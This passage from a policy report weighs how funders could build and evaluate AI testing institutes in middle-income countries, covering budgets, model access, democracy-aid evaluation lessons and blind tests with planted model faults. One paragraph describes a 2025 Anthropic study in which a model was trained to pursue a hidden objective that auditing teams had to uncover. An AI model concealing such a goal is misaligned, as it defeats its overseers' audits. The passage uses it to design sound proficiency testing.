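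Institutes that test commercial models need written terms of access more than they need money. In Adan and colleagues' review of the programmes that supplied African projects, none offered access that renewed automatically, and the commercial programmes did not publish their rules on what researchers may publish. Masakhane, an African research community, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The results may be sound, but the testers could not count on being able to repeat them. A small institute can buy ordinary access for a few thousand dollars, which at least means it does not rely on donated credits. For early or deeper access, members of a network could jointly negotiate multi-year agreements that give the company no veto over publication.

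### Two ways to spend $10 million

Suppose a foreign funder offers a middle-income country $2 million a year for five years. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Five-year spending, $ million | Buys the form | Buys the function |
|---|---|---|
| Building and launch | 2.0 | 0 |
| Office, security and record-keeping | 0 | 0.6 |
| Computing | 2.5 (own chips) | 1.25 (rented, plus model access) |
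| Foreign advisers | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Staff | 1.7 (eight people, two of them testers) | 1.8 (twelve people, nine of them testers) |
| Study visits, summits and short courses | 1.4 | 0 |
| Test writing and native-speaker graders | 0 | 1.25 |
| Grants to outside testers | 0 | 1.0 |
| Work with ministries that will use the results | 0 | 0.5 |
| Held back for years six to eight | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **10.0** |

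A budget that pays for the outward form of an institute has some advantages. A building can win the institute political support, owning chips means that no company can cut off its access to them, and the annual reports would be good from the first year. But advisers would do most of the testing, and when the money ended the government would be left with ageing chips and two testers.

The other budget pays $720,000 a year in salaries: $70,000 each for six engineers, $40,000 each for three language and sector specialists, and a combined $180,000 for a director, a lawyer and an administrator. The unit sits inside a regulator, and its engineers repeat the network's joint tests on their own set-up. One foreign adviser works with them for three years and then leaves. The outside testers, in universities and civil society, can check the unit's results, as private economists checked Argentina's inflation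 figures. They also give the country a place to keep its testing skills if the unit fails.

The exit terms are part of the budget from the start:

- The government pays a quarter of the salaries in year two, half in year three, three-quarters in year four and all of them in year five. This costs it $1.8 million, the same as the funder's share.
- Before hiring anyone, the regulator and the finance ministry agree a pay scale that the government can afford to keep.
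- The government gives the unit a legal right to inspect public AI systems and to publish what it finds.
- From year six, the funder releases the money it held back, for as long as the government keeps paying the salaries. The other running costs are $920,000 a year, so $3 million lasts a little over three years.

The funder needs permission to carry money over, which many aid agencies lack. When the reserve runs out, the government must find $1.64 million a year to continue everything, or about $1.2 million to cover only salaries, graders and computing.

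A finance ministry might still refuse to pay. If it misses the payment in year two, the funder will have spent about $3.5 million at most and can move the remaining money to the universities and civil society groups. Under the budget that buys the form, nobody would ask the ministry for money until year six.

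## How could a funder find out whether its support worked?

A funder would need to measure an institute's skill before support begins, compare it with similar bodies, and send independent evaluators back after the funding ends. Democracy donors rarely did these things. Funders of AI capacity have so far mostly counted the people they trained.

### What democracy assistance learned late

USAID had funded democracy projects for nearly two decades before it asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, how to tell which ones worked. The resulting report, *Improving Democracy Assistance* (2008), found plenty of data on judges trained and organisations funded, but little evidence that courts or local governments had improved as a result. Studying old projects could not supply that evidence, because their records lacked baselines (measurements taken before a project starts)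 and data on comparison groups.

The National Academies committee proposed a five-year trial. USAID would pick three or four kinds of project that it ran in many countries, and two or three untested assumptions, such as that public services improve when citizens oversee spending. It would test them using random assignment where possible. Most other projects would need only a baseline, a measure of outcomes and an untreated comparison group. The money would come from outside the country offices' budgets. The committee also asked Congress not to punish agencies for reporting failures, because hospitals and armies had found that people learn to hide failures when they are punished for them.

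*Lessons Learned from 27 DRG Impact Evaluations* (Findley, Starosta and Sabet, 2021) reviewed trials that USAID ran of its democracy projects. Some were well worth running. In Haiti, prisoners awaiting trial who received legal help were released sooner than those who did not, and the government changed its detention policy. In the Caribbean, a trial of family counselling found little effect, although earlier studies had reported enormous ones. But several trials included too few people to detect the effects that mattered most. Evaluators often fought with the organisations running the projects, a relationship the review called a "forced marriage", and USAID seldom used the results.

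Most projects were never tested in a trial. Between 2016 and 2020, USAID completed 173 outside evaluations of its democracy work for about $47 million, according to its *DRG Learning Digest*. This was less than 1 percent of its spending on that work, below an earlier target of 3 percent. The typical evaluation consisted of one visit of about three weeks, often without baseline data. Of 26 evaluations that researchers followed up, only six had led to a plan for acting on the findings.

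Donors kept counting trainees because the counts were cheap to collect and hard to dispute. GAO's *Democracy Assistance* (2009), an audit for Congress, described 96 standard indicators, including the numbers of judges, election officials and journalists trained. The State Department's *Standard Foreign Assistance Indicators* says such measures mainly track outputs "directly attributable" to American programmes. A donor can easily show that it trained 300 judges, but many things affect whether courts become fairer. USAID had also stopped requiring evaluations of every major project in 1995, and the number done each year fell from about 340 to 130 by 1999. When GAO asked what USAID had done about the 2008 recommendations, its answer included another count of trainees, the more than 200 people it had trained in impact evaluation.

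By 2024 USAID's democracy team had a cheaper way to evaluate the many projects that would never have a randomised trial. Evaluators would measure outcomes at the start, middle and end of a project, then check step by step whether the project could have caused any change. Sabet writes in *On Building Evidence* that the government dissolved the team in 2025.

### What AI capacity programmes report

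FAIR Forward, which ran from 2019 to 2026, is among the largest completed AI capacity-building programmes. Germany's development ministry, BMZ, funded it, and the development agency GIZ ran it in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) lists outputs of more than 256,000 people trained, 91 open datasets and over 50 open models. It also reports that 165 million people benefit from better governance frameworks. A number that large presumably counts everyone living under the national AI strategies the programme supported, but Kenya's latest budget has no dedicated money for its strategy.

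The report makes one claim about outcomes, which is that tools for detecting crop disease reached 116,000 Indian farmers, raised yields and cut pesticide use. But GIZ staff wrote the report and, according to its disclaimer, compiled the data "without any independent verification".

The programme's own account of its mistakes, FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned*, is more informative because it describes what happened afterwards, which annual totals leave out. It reports that hackathons rarely led to lasting products, even when the team spent a lot of time preparing the problem and brought in senior officials. Several public bodies received AI systems without a sound plan for maintaining them. One supplier kept a system running for free after its contract ended, and the system then shut down in a disorderly way. The team also found ethical assessments far more useful when they began before the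 system was built. But these are the staff's own recollections, and most don't name the country or the system, so an outsider cannot check them.

UNDP and BMZ's *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026) repeats the trainee count as evidence of progress, alongside 320 policymakers trained by the East African Community. Its evidence on AI4D, the Canadian and British programme behind the African Hub, is no better. It mentions the programme's Canadian funder for helping to set up a group that coordinates donors, which is also an output.

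Training fellowships come closer to measuring outcomes, because they can ask former fellows what they do now. MATS, an American fellowship for AI safety researchers, surveyed its early cohorts in 2024. A little under half replied, and about three-quarters of those were working on AI safety. Former fellows who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, and the fellows might have entered the field anyway. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could test this by choosing among them at random, then following up both those it accepted and those it turned away.

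The British government has evaluated training more carefully at home. Its *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), about a fund that helps smaller firms train staff in AI, collected baseline data before judging the effects. Donors could ask programmes abroad to collect baseline data too.

### What to measure in an AI testing body

A parliament can become better organised and still have no influence over ministers, so *M&E of Parliamentary Strengthening and Electoral Support Programmes* (McDevitt, 2008) advised donors to measure both. Funders of an AI testing body likewise need to measure its influence as well as how well it is organised.

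| Level | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Tests that local staff completed without an adviser | Staff may choose easy ones |
| Outcome | Planted faults found in blind tests, and false alarms | Testers may learn the exercise |
| Outcome | Share of unfavourable reports published, compared with favourable ones | Staff may soften a finding before it counts as unfavourable |
| Outcome | Decisions that officials changed because of a test | They may have planned the change already |
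| Impact | Dangerous answers in a sample of real conversations | New models may improve without any testing |
| Durability | Share of running costs that the national budget pays | The finance ministry may promise money and not release it |
| Durability | Trained testers still doing the work two years after support ends | In a team of nine, one departure moves the figure by 11 points |

Publication is the best sign of independence, but a simple count of publications can hide the suppression of unfavourable reports. Suppose an institute finishes twelve reports in two years, eight favourable to the government and the sponsor and four unfavourable. If it publishes seven of the favourable reports and one of the unfavourable ones, the total of eight looks healthy, although the institute released 88 percent of its favourable reports and only 25 percent of its unfavourable ones. To calculate these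 rates, the funder needs a register in which the institute enters every test when the test begins. Without one, a suppressed report leaves no trace, as nearly happened with the audit of the child-welfare system in Latin America.

To show whether support changed their decisions, officials should write down what they intend to do before they see the results. Greater public awareness is not enough to change what officials do, as a trial in Ghana shows. Some districts had government audits, some had scorecards from civil society groups, and others had neither. According to USAID Learning Lab's *DRG Impact Evaluation and Survey Reports*, citizens became more aware of badly performing projects, but officials did not manage the projects very differently.

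The baseline should also record conditions that may later explain the result. USAID Learning Lab's *Why We Should Stop Asking “What Works in Democracy Assistance”* describes a review of 25 years of projects in 18 post-conflict countries, where political will and the partner's spare staff time strongly affected whether the help worked. A funder that records both at the start is less able to blame them afterwards for a failure they didn't cause.

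### Designs for a handful of countries

A funder that supports only five or six countries cannot easily randomise which ones receive support, but it can randomise the order in which they start. Suppose six countries will all receive support, with two starting in each of three years, and the funder draws lots to decide which start when. Independent testers score all six every year. If each country's scores rise soon after its own start, and not before, the support is the likely cause. By contrast, a new generation of models that made testing easier would raise all six countries' scores at once.

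Six countries can be divided among three starting years, two per year, in 90 ways. If support did nothing, the real order would fit the results better than all the others only about once in 90 draws, or 1.1 percent of the time. Four countries starting one at a time can be ordered in 24 ways, so the lowest possible percentage is about 4. With three countries it is 17 percent, so even a perfect pattern could easily be luck.

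Staggered starts have drawbacks. Ministers dislike lotteries, and waiting countries may learn from those already in the programme, particularly if they meet in the same network. The effect must also appear before the last countries begin, so the design works better for testing skill than for a budget transfer that takes five years.

A matched comparison pairs each supported body with a similar one that gets no support. The matching should cover earlier trends as well as size and budget, because donors tend to choose bodies that are already improving. The most useful comparison is a body that applied for the same support and narrowly missed it, since its leaders also wanted the help. A funder would have to pay these unsupported bodies to be measured, and some would refuse.

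Process tracing can be done in a single country. Evaluators set out the steps by which support should lead to a result, list rival explanations, and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. For example, suppose a health ministry drops a chatbot four months after testers found that it gave dangerous answers. If the minister decided before the test report arrived, the test cannot have been the reason. If she read the report before deciding, that shows only that the test could have been the reason. A memo citing the dangerous answers as grounds for cancelling would be strong evidence, unless the ministry had lost its budget the same month and wanted another reason to give for cancelling.

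None of these designs shows whether an institution lasts. Finding that out requires going back after the support ends. KfW, Germany's development bank, evaluates projects after they have ended and publishes a success rate, so this is practical for a public funder. Visits to an AI testing body two and five years after the last payment would be enough to see whether the staff remained and still tested new systems. FAIR Forward would be a good place to start because it has only 91 datasets, and a small team could check in 2028 how many still have a maintainer and users.

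The contract and money for return visits should be held outside the donor agency. A visit that USAID had planned for 2027 would have been lost when the agency closed.

### A blind test with planted faults

Medical laboratories have long used blind proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it already knows. In an AI version, outside engineers would plant a fault in each of several open models, such as a wrong dose for one drug when the question is in Swahili, or a readiness to reveal patient records to anyone claiming to be a doctor. They would mix these with models that have no planted fault, because otherwise an institute that flagged every model would get full marks. The institute's testers would not know which models were which.

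In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A funder therefore has to give the institute the same access in every round, or it will be measuring access instead of skill.

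Suppose an institute finds 12 of 20 planted faults before support begins and 17 of 20 two years later. This rise from 60 to 85 percent is weak evidence of improvement. If the testers' skill never changed and they found about 72 percent of such faults on average, two rounds of 20 would still differ by five or more faults about 11 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5 percent. The true gain could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 50 percentage points.

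To detect a real rise from 60 to 85 percent, a funder needs more faults. The usual standard is a 5 percent chance of announcing a gain or loss that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of noticing one that is. These give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula, and 0.725 is the average of the two success rates:

faults per round = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.725 × 0.275) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 49

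With 20 faults per round, the funder would notice a real gain of this size only about four times in ten.

The figure of 49 assumes that the faults are independent, so that finding one doesn't make finding another more likely. But if engineers put five faults in each model, a team that understands one model may find all five. A modest correlation of 0.2 between faults in the same model raises the requirement by a factor of 1.8, to about 88. A higher score still doesn't show that the support caused the improvement, since free testing software may have improved over the two years. Adding an unsupported institute for comparison would address that, but each institute would then need more than 100 faults per round, because chance would affect four scores instead of two.

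Few institutes have time for 100 planted faults a year, but several could share a pool of them, perhaps through the network that already runs joint tests. The funder could then combine results across countries to learn whether its programme worked on average, though it could not be sure about any one institute.

### When testers learn the exercise

Scores can rise because testers have learned the engineers' habits. By the second round, they may know that every faulty model has exactly one fault and that it often involves a drug dose. Different engineers should therefore write the faults for each round and vary the number per model. The second round could also happen to be easier, so the funder can prepare two sets of faults and have half of the institutes take them in the opposite order.

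Testers also try harder when they know they are being examined. With the director's agreement, a ministry could submit some of the faulty models as ordinary testing requests to see how the institute normally works. This would use publicly funded staff time, so a few a year is probably the limit.

However well they are designed, planted faults are limited to what somebody could think of, and the worst real faults may be ones that nobody thought of. The funder should also keep a list of faults found after the institute tested and approved a system. The list will be short and incomplete, but its faults will come from systems handling real patients and benefit claims.

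### Who pays the evaluator?

A donor often decides what evaluators examine, as well as paying them. In its evaluation report for 2024, GIZ (2025) states that its clients generally set the frame of reference for its evaluations, although it also follows common international criteria. Within such a frame, an honest evaluator may never ask awkward questions, such as whether the sponsor's favourite company ever received a bad test result.

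The National Academies committee wanted evaluators kept separate from the organisations running the projects, but Findley and colleagues found that this separation caused some of the conflict. They recommended evaluation teams that include the organisation running the project. This may help evaluators avoid designing a trial that nobody can carry out, but if they work too closely with the project, they may start hoping for the same result as the people running it.

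The two roles can be separated in time. The institute, the funder and the evaluators agree on measures and a timetable and publish them before the work starts. After that, only the evaluators collect and score the data, and nobody can veto publication of the results. A pooled fund or a research council could choose the evaluators, so that their next contract does not depend on pleasing one donor. At least one evaluator should come from the recipient country, since a local team can return cheaply and will notice if the testing unit has switched from testing to communications work.

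USAID's old target of 3 percent would provide $300,000 for evaluating the $10 million programme costed in the previous section. At illustrative prices, $200,000 would pay for a baseline, a final visit and two return visits, and the other $100,000 would go towards the shared pool of planted faults.

Payments are safer when they depend on facts that are harder to fake than the scores, such as whether the finance ministry has paid the testers' salaries. Tying payments to the scores would give the institute a strong reason to train for the exercise and the government a reason to find out what is in it. The funder can use the scores to decide what kind of help to offer next, and it should write down in advance which result would lead it to end its support.
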